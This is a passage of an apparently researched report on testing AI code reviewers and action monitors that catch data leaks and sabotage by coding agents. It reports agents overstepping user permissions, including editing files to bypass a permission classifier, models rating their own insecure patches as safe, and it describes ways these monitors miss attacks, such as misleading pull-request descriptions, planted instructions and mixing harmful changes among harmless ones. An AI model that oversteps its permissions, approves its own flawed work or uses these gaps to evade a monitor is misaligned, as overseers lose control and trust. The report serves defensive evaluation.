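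Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tried to test this on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They used what they called "hypocrite commits", changes that appear useful but introduce a flaw. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020), they say they e-mailed three such patches, each under five lines long, to kernel developers. When a maintainer responded favourably, they revealed the flaw and supplied a correct patch. They presented the experiment as evidence that the method was practical, and said no flawed patch entered the kernel.

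The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later disputed the implication that review had failed. It found that none of the buggy code reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. This doesn't show how well the reviewers did, because the researchers themselves stopped patches that had received a favourable response. Three patches are also too few to estimate a miss rate. Even if maintainers had approved all three, the true miss rate could have been as low as 29%, at 95% confidence.

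Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper in April 2021, after a leading security conference had accepted it. They wrote that they had been wrong to study the kernel community without its consent and to waste its time, and that they didn't want the paper to become a model for other research. The researchers explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021) that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches.

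Warnings do change what reviewers find, but critics didn't accept this difficulty as a reason to skip consent. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a researcher who had complained to the conference argued that wasted time counts as harm and that deception made matters worse. He said such research needs either informed consent or, in rare cases, close supervision by an independent committee. The university's ethics board had ruled that the study wasn't human research, but the researchers had asked for that ruling only after people objected. Another commenter thought comparing a bad patch to unethical medical experiments trivialised those experiments.

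The same discussion included the example of companies that send fake phishing e-mails to their own staff. Senior managers authorise these tests, and employees have usually agreed to security monitoring in general terms. A company could test its code reviewers similarly by planting changes that would leak only dummy secrets and removing them before they are merged. The reviewers would know that such tests happen, but not which pull requests were tests.

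## Tests of AI reviewers that read code changes

Researchers can test AI reviewers with planted changes more easily than they can test people. They can show a model hundreds of planted changes, each in a new session, so one test doesn't warn the model about the next, and the tests don't take up maintainers' time. But few published tests focus on leaks, so the evidence about data theft is mostly indirect.

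### What a reviewer reads and returns

Every AI reviewer gets the diff. Some also get the pull request's description, the rest of the repository and the history of earlier changes. The description explains what the change is for, and the repository shows what the changed lines connect to. For example, a diff may show that a program sends a value to an address taken from its settings, but the reviewer needs the rest of the code to see what the value contains and where the address leads.

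In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI built the reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. They write that most earlier attempts gave the model only the diff and sometimes a little surrounding code, which is fast but often misses how a change interacts with the rest of the program. When they let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

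Most products comment on a code change and leave people to decide whether to merge it. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different type of problem. Another step checks their findings against what the code does. The service then comments on the relevant lines and gives each problem a severity level, but never blocks a merge by itself. By default it looks for bugs that would break a working product. Teams can add their own rules, and Anthropic's sample rules include a check that log lines contain no email addresses, user IDs or request bodies.

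GitHub's Copilot reviewer also reads the whole repository, and gives an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. In a preview feature, its approval can count towards the number of approvals a project requires. A project that requires only one could merge a change that no person has read, although GitHub advises teams to add a human review. The reviewer skips some file types, which GitHub lists, so other checks have to cover those. Both companies' reviewers take instructions from files in the repository, so it is sensible to have a person approve any change to those files.

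Thorough review can be expensive. Anthropic's service costs $15 to $25 per review on average, so a company with 10,000 pull requests a week would pay $150,000 to $250,000 a week. GitHub estimates that a review by its service costs $0.25 to $5 at the default setting, excluding computing time on its build servers.

A vendor's settings for finding bugs may also be wrong for finding leaks. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a lower detection rate to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want the reviewer to comment only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a finding is correct, $S$ the cost it saves if so, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the additional harm done by a false alarm. A comment is worthwhile if

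$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose $V$ and $F$ are ten minutes of work each. For a bug that would cause an hour of work, the reviewer should comment only if it is at least 29% sure. For a leak that would cause 1,000 hours of work, it should comment if the probability is above about 1 in 3,000. In practice, developers who got thousands of false alarms for each real leak would stop reading the reviewer's comments, so $F$ would rise. But the calculation suggests that a company should set a lower threshold for possible leaks than for ordinary bugs, and perhaps send those findings to a security team instead of the developer.

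A reviewer needs the description of a code change to tell whether the change does more than it should, but whoever writes a harmful change also writes its description and can use it to mislead the reviewer. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the accompanying text while keeping the code the same changed the verdicts of all eight models tested. A team could run a second review without the description and have a person examine the change if the two verdicts differ.

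### An early test on whole packages

One of the first large tests of language models on malicious code used packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024), Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on 5,115 packages, of which 2,180 were malicious. They compared the models with CodeQL running 39 rules that earlier researchers had written to find malicious JavaScript.

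The model was instructed to list sources, sinks and the paths between them, much as a taint tracker does. The model wrote several reports on each file, criticised them and combined them into a final report with a malware score between 0 and 1. A package counted as malicious if any of its files scored above 0.5.

| Detector | Harmless packages flagged | Malicious packages missed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 39 custom rules | 684 (23%) | 60 (2.8%) |
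| GPT-3.5 | 195 (6.6%) | 52 (2.4%) |
| GPT-4 | 3 (0.1%) | 90 (4.1%) |

GPT-4 greatly reduced the false alarms and missed slightly more malware. CodeQL's miss rate was low partly because the earlier researchers had developed its rules on the same collection of malicious packages. Most of GPT-3.5's false alarms described behavior that was not in the code. Given a file containing only the words "place holder", it reported that the code was probably collecting system information and sending it to an outside server.

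Data theft was the largest category among the detected packages, with 736 cases, so this test is more relevant to leaks than most. But its results are a poor guide to performance on pull requests, as with the trials of Python package scanners. In one example, the script's only apparent purpose was to collect details about the computer and send them elsewhere. The sample also excluded very large packages, and 43% of it was malicious. If one item in 10,000 were malicious and GPT-4's error rates stayed the same, only about 9% of the items it flagged would be malicious.

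Zahan and colleagues also tried sending the models only the files that CodeQL had flagged. This cut the cost of running GPT-4 from about $2,014 to $482, but the models can't detect malicious code in files that CodeQL fails to flag.

Harmless programs that behave like malware still cause false alarms. When researchers checked 1,553 repositories flagged by the scanner in *MalTotal* (2026), they found 502 were harmless. Many of these were legitimate tools for remote administration or system monitoring. Credential theft was among the most common kinds of malicious code the researchers confirmed.

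### When the agent may be the culprit

If the danger is a stolen account or a careless mistake, a company can choose whichever reviewer detects the most leaks for an acceptable number of false alarms. The choice is harder if the agent may have hidden the leak for its own reasons. A second copy of the same model could share the agent's aims and therefore approve the change. A trusted monitor avoids this problem, but it is usually a weaker model than the agent, so it may not understand everything the agent writes.

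The operators' trust is also only a belief based on what they know about the model's training and behaviour. They can depend less on a single model by using several from different developers, but Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that candidate monitors differed widely in skill and that mixing model families brought no measurable improvement. A company should therefore measure how well each candidate detects harmful code before paying for models from several developers.

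Codex doesn't separate author and reviewer in this way. Trębacz and colleagues say that both are the same underlying model given different tasks, and that OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. One sign would be the reviewer becoming less useful on Codex's code than on people's. Developers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. OpenAI considers these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight hasn't weakened much. But the rates mainly reflect ordinary bugs, and they would barely change if the model overlooked one deliberate leak in 10,000 changes.

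A model can also be too lenient with its own work without having any hidden aim. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models to judge code and other actions. The models saw the same action either in the conversation in which they had apparently produced it or in a new conversation, as material supplied by a user. They tended to rate actions as safer and more correct in the first case.

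The effect was strongest when the model had actually written the code. In one test, the researchers measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a random patch that passes a project's tests above a random patch that fails them. AUROC was 0.99 when the model judged patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it judged its own work in a follow-up message, and 0.89 when it wrote and judged the patch in a single reply. Most of the drop came from generous ratings for faulty patches.

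Another test used insecure patches that models had written after reading planted instructions in a project's comments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when judging it as its own earlier work. Giving one model more room to reason did not consistently help.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the structure of the conversation. Developers can easily reduce it by starting the review in a new conversation, but they may not notice that they need to, because the bias was often weak or absent when models judged code from other sources. In the patch test, ratings of another model's code had an AUROC of 0.99 in every format. A benchmark made of fixed examples can therefore make self-review look more reliable than it is.

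Starting a new conversation solves only this problem. If a model has aims of its own, it may recognise and protect another copy's work in any conversation, and the operators would still need a trusted monitor.

### PRWeaver

*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested reviewers on complete pull requests in real projects. Its benchmark contains 208 attacks (195 in Python and 13 in TypeScript) on ten open-source repositories.

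Wang and colleagues had coding agents look for plausible risks in each project, then write a harmful change and a program that exploited it. They kept an attack only if the exploit failed on the original code but worked on the changed code, and the changed code still passed the project's own tests. Each attack also had to split into several pull requests, all necessary for it to work. Two people then independently checked whether the changes looked plausible, and agreed on 94.1% of their labels before discussing them.

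These checks make the benchmark's labels unusually reliable, because any attack a reviewer misses has been shown to work. In many datasets of flawed code, someone has only judged that an attack would work.

Wang and colleagues tested three review tools with their normal instructions, running each tool with two models. One of the three was OpenCodeReview, an open-source tool from the Chinese company Alibaba. A review counted as a detection only if it identified what the attack made possible and linked it to one of the pull requests responsible.

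| Review tool | Model | Attack in one pull request | Attack split across several |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% | 47% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% |
| Copilot Code Review | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 62% |
| Copilot Code Review | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 65% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 79% |

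Even the best combination of model and tool missed about a fifth of the attacks when shown the whole attack at once. Detection with Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 56% to 67% depending on the tool. All the models were small or mid-sized, so stronger ones might do better.

Splitting an attack across several pull requests didn't help it get through. Detection stayed the same for one combination and rose by one to five points for the others, probably because each additional pull request gives the reviewer another chance to notice something, and one correct finding was enough. The small differences may be partly due to chance, since each combination reviewed each version of an attack only once.

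The amount of code the tools reviewed at a time had a far larger effect. Wang and colleagues placed 24 genuine, harmless pull requests among the parts of each attack and tested the three tools with Claude Haiku 4.5. The tools found 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed one pull request at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed the whole series together.

This complicates the advice from detection theory to examine an agent's past changes together. The theory describes the best possible detector, which never does worse with more data, but a language model can overlook a relevant change among many irrelevant ones. A company that wants to look for patterns over time should therefore also review each change separately, or first use a program to select related changes.

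When 16 harmless pull requests were mixed in with the parts of the attack, detection fell by 4 to 11 points if the reviewers could not inspect earlier changes. The safest arrangement in these tests was to review one change at a time and let the reviewer look up earlier ones.

An AI reviewer can also find a harmful change but misjudge its purpose. In an attack that weakened a login feature, one tool accurately described both harmful edits but treated them as a deliberate compromise between security and convenience. Taint trackers have a similar limitation, since they can detect a real data flow without showing whether the company permits it.

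Data exposure is only one of the benchmark's six types of risk, so the overall rates are not detection rates for leaks. The other five are flaws in authorisation, authentication, financial checks, the availability of workflows and the handling of unsafe input. The exploits also work through parts of the application that an attacker can reach. Such changes may let outsiders collect data, whereas code that sends a key to an outside server leaks it without the attacker having to access the application.

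Wang and colleagues scored the tools only on attacks, so they report no false-positive rate, and without one a company can't estimate the tools' precision in daily use. A detection counted only if it identified the planted attack, so a tool couldn't score well by rejecting every change without explanation. But it could raise its score by listing many possible problems in each change.

General-purpose AI reviewers comment often. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Many of those comments were useful, but a company can't treat each one as a warning of a possible leak. It would have to count only findings about security or data, and measure how often those appear on harmless changes.

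*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, a tool that vets code changes by running the program, without an AI reviewer. Its developers ran it 20 times on each of 432 real, legitimate changes, and it raised false alarms in 17 of the 8,640 runs, or 0.2%. The false alarms came from seven of the changes, several of them very large merges. At the same average rate, a company with 10,000 pull requests a week would get about 20 false alarms a week.

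### Summarising the security effects of a change

An AI reviewer may do better if a program first works out some of the consequences of a change. *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage When Coding Agents Are Insider Threats*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tests this idea on infrastructure as code, meaning files that describe a company's servers, networks and access permissions so that a tool can set them up automatically.

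The monitor works in two stages. First, a conventional program generates the full infrastructure description before and after the change and lists the differences that affect security. A trusted model then reads this list and the code diff, and scores the change. A companion paper, *Democratizing Agent Deployment Safety*, explains that the program compares graphs of how control and data flow through the system, which is why the method is called an information flow graph (IFG) monitor.

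The summary helps because a small edit can have a large effect that the diff doesn't show. If a change moves a database into another network group, the diff may contain only the new group's name, while the group's rules are in a different file. Without the summary, a reviewer has to find those rules and work out what they mean for the database. The summary can state the result directly, such as that computers outside the company can now reach the database. Because the program that produces the summary follows fixed rules, a persuasive description of the change can't alter its output, though the description could still influence the model that reads the summary.

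The researchers compared three monitors after setting each to flag 1% of harmless changes.

| Monitor | Sabotage missed | Needs training |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the diff only | 11.6% | No |
| Model with the diff and IFG summary | 3.5% | No |
| Best trained ensemble | 0.0% | Yes |

The summary removed about 70% of the misses without adding false alarms. The trained ensemble, which combines several signals using a method called a random forest, did better still. But a company needs suitable examples to train such a system, and according to the companion paper, many organisations lack the resources to maintain one. A trained monitor may also learn peculiarities of its test data. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) shows that a monitor can score highly on another benchmark by recognising who wrote the code, without detecting any sabotage.

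The IFG monitor can also reverse suspicious changes before they take effect. The trained ensemble cannot act that early, according to the companion paper. With the IFG monitor in this mode, the share of runs in which an agent completed both its assigned task and the sabotage fell from 73.1% to 5.0%. Honest agents' task completion rate also fell, by a preliminary estimate of 8 percentage points. This drop is larger than a 1% false-positive rate might suggest, perhaps because an agent makes several changes during a task or because this mode used a different threshold.

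The agents' sabotage weakened security settings, such as access controls, logging and network boundaries, but none of it was data theft. The monitor might prevent leaks that a weaker setting could later allow. But if a change to an application copies a key into an outgoing request, the infrastructure and its permissions may stay the same, and the summary would then contain nothing unusual.

A similar summary for application code would need taint tracking. It is harder to compute because infrastructure files mostly describe a desired setup, while an application can behave differently with every input. If the analysis failed to follow a secret through one step, the summary could lead the model to wrongly classify the change as safe.

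### Why the miss rates differ so much

The best reviewer in PRWeaver missed 21% of attacks, while the IFG monitor missed 3.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different code and different harmful changes, and the 3.5% covers only successful sabotage of the kinds the monitor was meant to catch.

The IFG and PRWeaver tests also counted detections differently. The IFG monitor only had to give a harmful change a high enough score. PRWeaver required a correct explanation, so a reviewer that flagged a change for the wrong reason got no credit. This demanding standard is useful because a developer may dismiss a vague or mistaken warning.

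The IFG study fixed the false-positive rate at 1%, while PRWeaver used each tool's normal settings, which may be stricter or looser. PRWeaver does not report a false-positive rate, so the results cannot be adjusted for this difference. Even a 1% rate could be acceptable if the monitor checked only infrastructure changes. If 300 of a company's 10,000 weekly pull requests changed its infrastructure, the monitor would raise about three false alarms a week.

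The reviewers had different jobs as well. The IFG monitor looks only for sabotage, while the tools in PRWeaver are general reviewers that also look for ordinary bugs. The human reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment did much better when told to look for security problems. AI reviewers may also find more leaks when told to look for them, but PRWeaver didn't test this.

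## Tests of monitors that watch an agent's actions

A reviewer reading a diff has to predict what the code will do once merged. An action monitor checks a command or network request just before the agent carries it out, when the destination is often visible. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent prepared to post a script on a public code-sharing site to share it for debugging. A secret scanner might have found nothing in the script, but a monitor can flag the destination.

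Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a report on tests that the British AI safety company ran with Anthropic, describes a trade-off in timing. A monitor that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent makes it will also block changes that would never have caused harm. If it waits until the agent runs or publishes the code, it has fewer chances to act. It may have no later chance if the code leaks data only when it runs on the servers of the company using the agent, because the agent doesn't run it there.

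### How auto mode makes a decision

Both Anthropic and outside researchers have published tests of Claude Code's auto mode, which treats an agent's actions in three ways:

- Reading files and searching code need no check, because these tools can't change anything. Users can also exempt specific commands, such as a code formatter, but auto mode suspends exemptions known to permit almost any program.
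- Edits to files inside the project also need no check, apart from edits to certain protected locations.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, from shell commands to tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

An agent can open a file that contains a key without triggering a check, so the classifier has to detect the key when the agent sends it out.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, and it is told to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it answers, and may allow the action. Most actions pass the first stage, so auto mode spends time on reasoning only for the doubtful ones.

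The classifier's default rules list more than 20 types of action to block. Several concern leaks, such as sending internal data outside the company, searching credential stores for a usable credential, and sending data to a service the user never mentioned.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. It removes the outputs because they can contain planted instructions. A separate filter scans the outputs for these instructions and warns the agent about them. The classifier therefore lacks some useful facts. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

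Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and outputs made it worse at recognising overstepping. It missed the fewest cases when given only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Auto mode's classifier can catch an agent that hides its intentions. A monitor that reads reasoning, such as OpenAI's internal one, can catch a harmful plan whose individual actions look ordinary. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

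When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to decide, or ends the run if no user is present. Most false alarms therefore lead to a retry instead of interrupting a person. But an agent trying to leak data also gets more than one attempt, so the miss rate for single actions understates the risk it poses.

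### Leaks written into the project

The classifier does not check edits inside the project, because developers can review them later through version control. Diff review is therefore the main way to catch a leak that the agent writes into an application's source code.

The classifier checks some of this code a second time. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier still has the script's text from the earlier edit and is instructed to judge what the script does. It also checks what the agent pushes to the code host. According to Anthropic's official documentation, *Configure auto mode*, auto mode permits ordinary pushes and new pull requests by default. But it should block a push that adds a secret or would send secrets outside when a build server or deployment system runs the code.

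The documentation gives no miss rate for this check and doesn't clearly describe it as covering code that sends out customer records once the application is in use. A company can require a person to approve every push, but that person may have to find the leak in the same diff.

### Anthropic's tests

In March 2026, Anthropic reported results for three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | After stage one | After both stages |
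|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has stopped, so it reduces false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage caught. In this test, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that had been stopped, 4% of the exfiltration attempts and 11% of the overstepping actions.

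In a session with 200 actions like those in the first test set, stage one alone would wrongly block about 17, close to the limit of 20 at which auto mode turns to the user. The two stages together would wrongly block fewer than one on average. However, they missed 57 of the 1,000 attempts, while stage one alone missed 18. A company worried mainly about leaks might therefore still prefer stage one alone, though it would get about 21 times as many false alarms.

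If one action in 10,000 were an attempted leak, only about 2% of the actions blocked would be real attempts, even with both stages. That rate is tolerable because the alarms go to the agent instead of a security team.

The exfiltration set is more relevant to hidden leaks than the benchmarks for secret scanners, because many of its attempts were disguised. The attempts included web requests carrying sensitive data and pushes to untrusted repositories. But they were all artificial, so the 5.7% applies only to the kinds of leak the test's designers thought of.

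The 17% miss rate comes from only nine misses, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because each case required an agent to attempt something dangerous during real work and someone to notice. It therefore leaves out any overstepping that no one noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily given it permission to overwrite the branch's history. The exfiltration attempts may have been easier to judge because users seldom say anything that sounds like consent to a leak.

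Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number". It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

No attack succeeded against auto mode in the commissioned test of planted instructions, but this result provides much less evidence about the classifier. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

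### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The attacks covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

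On the unseen attacks alone, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on this set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 7.8%. This suggests that most of the improvement carries over to new attacks of a similar kind.

Anthropic doesn't give a separate result for exfiltration or a false-positive rate for the strengthened classifier, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions of every kind. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to better information about the agent's environment. It also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

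### Checking where the data goes

Some of the new information was about where code is sent. Code that is routinely pushed to a team's private repository can be a leak if it is pushed to a public one, so the classifier now checks whether a push or pull request goes to a public, private or trusted place. Its rules also distinguish secrets from confidential material. An agent may put confidential code in a repository because it is private, but that isn't enough reason to put passwords or personal data there.

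By default, auto mode trusts only the current project and its linked repositories. Companies list their other code hosts, storage and internal domains in ordinary sentences, and the classifier treats data sent anywhere else as a possible leak. Auto mode will block routine work if the list is too short, and the classifier may let a leak through if the list includes a whole code host where outsiders also have accounts.

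The check also depends on knowing which repositories are public. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its name and host, the user's messages, or the agent's commands indicate that it is public. The classifier doesn't receive command output, so it doesn't get the result if the agent looks up whether a repository is public. A team that works in public repositories should therefore say so in its settings.

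Anthropic has also instructed the classifier never to approve exfiltration, even if the user asks for it. Users who want to send the data have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This should prevent the classifier from treating a vague request as consent to a leak, provided it recognises the action as exfiltration. A company can lose this protection by accident, because its own list of absolute bans replaces the built-in one unless the company explicitly keeps the defaults.

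A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs, without relying on a model's judgment. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends combining a sandbox with auto mode for extra protection. A sandbox that blocks connections to unapproved addresses stops leaks to those addresses even when the classifier has approved the command.

### Ambiguous requests

Auto mode did far worse in an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. Many requests were vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when some of the matching jobs belonged to a colleague. The researchers decided in advance which items the agent could change, and counted an action as unsafe if it changed anything else.

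| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits show how an exemption for routine coding can let other actions through. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, and the classifier never checked the edit. Ji and colleagues saw no attempt to evade the monitor; the agents used whatever tool was available.

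These rates are compatible with Anthropic's. Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls came from ordinary work, in which most actions are clearly harmless, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. Their test also excluded data exfiltration, so the 70.3% miss rate doesn't apply to leaks.

The labels explain much of the remaining difference. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. The agents attempted 143 unsafe actions, 132 of which broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool output. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating whose items the agent could change and where, and had each product's checker judge the same actions again.

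| Product | Missed before | Missed after | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating clear limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas auto mode's second stage reduces one but increases the other. Stronger checker models didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a stronger checker, while Claude Code's stronger checker refused to complete the second stage, and the product treats that refusal as a block. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an unsafe action.

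The exact rates are uncertain because Claude Code attempted only 24 unsafe actions, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three passes under the original requests. The added sentences came from the test's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a company's own rules may not be.

A company's rules determine whether an agent may copy customer records to a particular storage service, so a classifier that doesn't know those rules has to guess whether the copy is a leak. A list of trusted destinations helps, but the company also has to specify which data may go to each one.

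### Commands that hide their effects

A monitor with a complete set of rules can still miss a leak if the command doesn't show what it will do. An agent may run a script that came with the project, and the classifier may never receive the script's contents because it isn't given the output of file reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox without network access before deciding whether to approve it. Caper records file changes, reads of credentials and attempted connections, and gives a summary to a language model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

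In one test, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The script read a file of credentials and tried to connect to outside addresses. The command revealed neither step, but Caper's summary listed both, and the model blocked the command before any data could leave.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode's own classifier inside Claude Code, using the same models for both. Of 682 tasks that included information leaks and outbound connections, 14.8% ended in harm with the classifier and 10.0% with Caper. Of 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed files, 62.7% ended in harm with the classifier and 6.9% with Caper. The classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so these results reflect auto mode's design more than the product customers use.

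Seeing a summary of the command's effects also reduced false alarms. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command. In a separate version of the test outside Claude Code, a model that read the whole conversation but not the summary blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the summary, it blocked 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The median approval time stayed at about three seconds.

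Caper observes only one run, so it can miss code that behaves differently at another time or on another machine. Like auto mode, it doesn't check file edits when the agent makes them. When an agent adds a leak to an application, Caper can detect it only if a later command runs the leaking code in the sandbox.

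## What companies report from detectors in daily use

Reports from daily use are better evidence about false alarms than about misses. A company that runs a detector every day can check its alarms and count the false ones, but a missed leak leaves no record unless someone discovers it later. Tests with planted attacks can measure the miss rate because the testers know which items are harmful.

### Datadog's reviewer

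Datadog's AI reviewer, BewAIre, began as an internal hackday experiment. It now reads the diffs of nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, along with details such as the author and the type of repository. It labels each change harmless or malicious, explains any malicious verdict, and alerts security engineers. Lamb and colleagues say the process starts with pull requests that developers have already merged. An alert at that point may come too late to stop code that leaks a key as soon as a build server runs it.

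Some diffs are too long for a model to read at once, and the reviewer became less accurate on large changes. Datadog's program therefore splits a large diff into pieces, preferably between files, otherwise at a line break, and in the middle of a line only if neither is possible. The model judges the pieces one after another. If it calls even one piece malicious, the whole pull request counts as malicious.

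This rule makes false alarms more likely on large changes. If the model wrongly flagged 0.03% of pieces, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 3% of harmless changes split into 100 pieces. Splitting can also separate the code that reads a secret from the code that sends it out, so each piece looks harmless. Datadog limits the number of pieces to control the running time, but Lamb and colleagues don't explain what happens to the rest of a diff that exceeds the limit.

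The first prototypes flagged more than 10% of harmless changes, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week at the current volume. Over six months, the team reduced the rate to below 0.03%, or about three a week. It listed known false alarms in the model's instructions, excluded patterns it considered safe, such as demo environments, and added hundreds of labelled pull requests to its data. It also ran the reviewer for several months in shadow mode, meaning that the reviewer checked real work without affecting it. Security staff classified every alert as correct or false, and the team used their answers to adjust the instructions.

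Lamb and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better instructions and data, and less of it to newer models. Much of that work was specific to Datadog's own code, so another company is unlikely to start at 0.03%. Each exclusion also creates a place where the detector would miss a real leak.

### Testing Datadog's figures

On a test set of "hundreds of PRs", Datadog reports accuracy above 99.3%, balanced accuracy above 93.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.03%. It gives no miss rate, but the other figures imply one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed. With a miss rate of $m$ and a false-positive rate of $f$,

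$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1-m)+(1-f)}{2}$$

Setting this to 0.935 and $f$ to 0.0003 gives $1-m = 1.87 - 0.9997 \approx 0.87$. Datadog gives 93.5% as a minimum, so the reviewer caught at least about 87% of the harmful changes and missed at most about 13%.

This estimate rests on few harmful changes. The overall error rate of 0.7% fits these figures only if about 5% of the test set was harmful. In a set of 700 changes, that would be about 36 harmful ones, of which the reviewer missed five. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar attacks could be anywhere from about 6% to 29%, at 95% confidence.

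The same set is far too small to establish a false-positive rate of 0.03%, because one false alarm among its 664 harmless changes would be a rate of 0.15%. The only larger set that Lamb and colleagues describe is the shadow trial. Three months at 10,000 pull requests a week would give about 130,000 changes. A rate of 0.03% would then mean about 39 false alarms, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.02% and 0.04%. The trial is a plausible source for the figure, but Datadog lists the figure among the test set's results and publishes no counts from the trial.

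The answer to this question hardly affects the 87% estimate, because even a 1% false-positive rate on the test set would raise it only to 88%. But the shadow trial can't confirm the estimate, because the security staff checked only the alerts.

Datadog also reports that the reviewer caught every malicious commit connected with known attacks on npm packages. The result is valuable because these attacks were real, but they were already known. The test set also includes simulated attacks that Datadog designed to be hard to detect, some involving stolen credentials. The misses may have come mainly from the simulated attacks, in which case 87% would be the better guide to how well the reviewer detects hidden leaks.

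### A second stage, and whole packages

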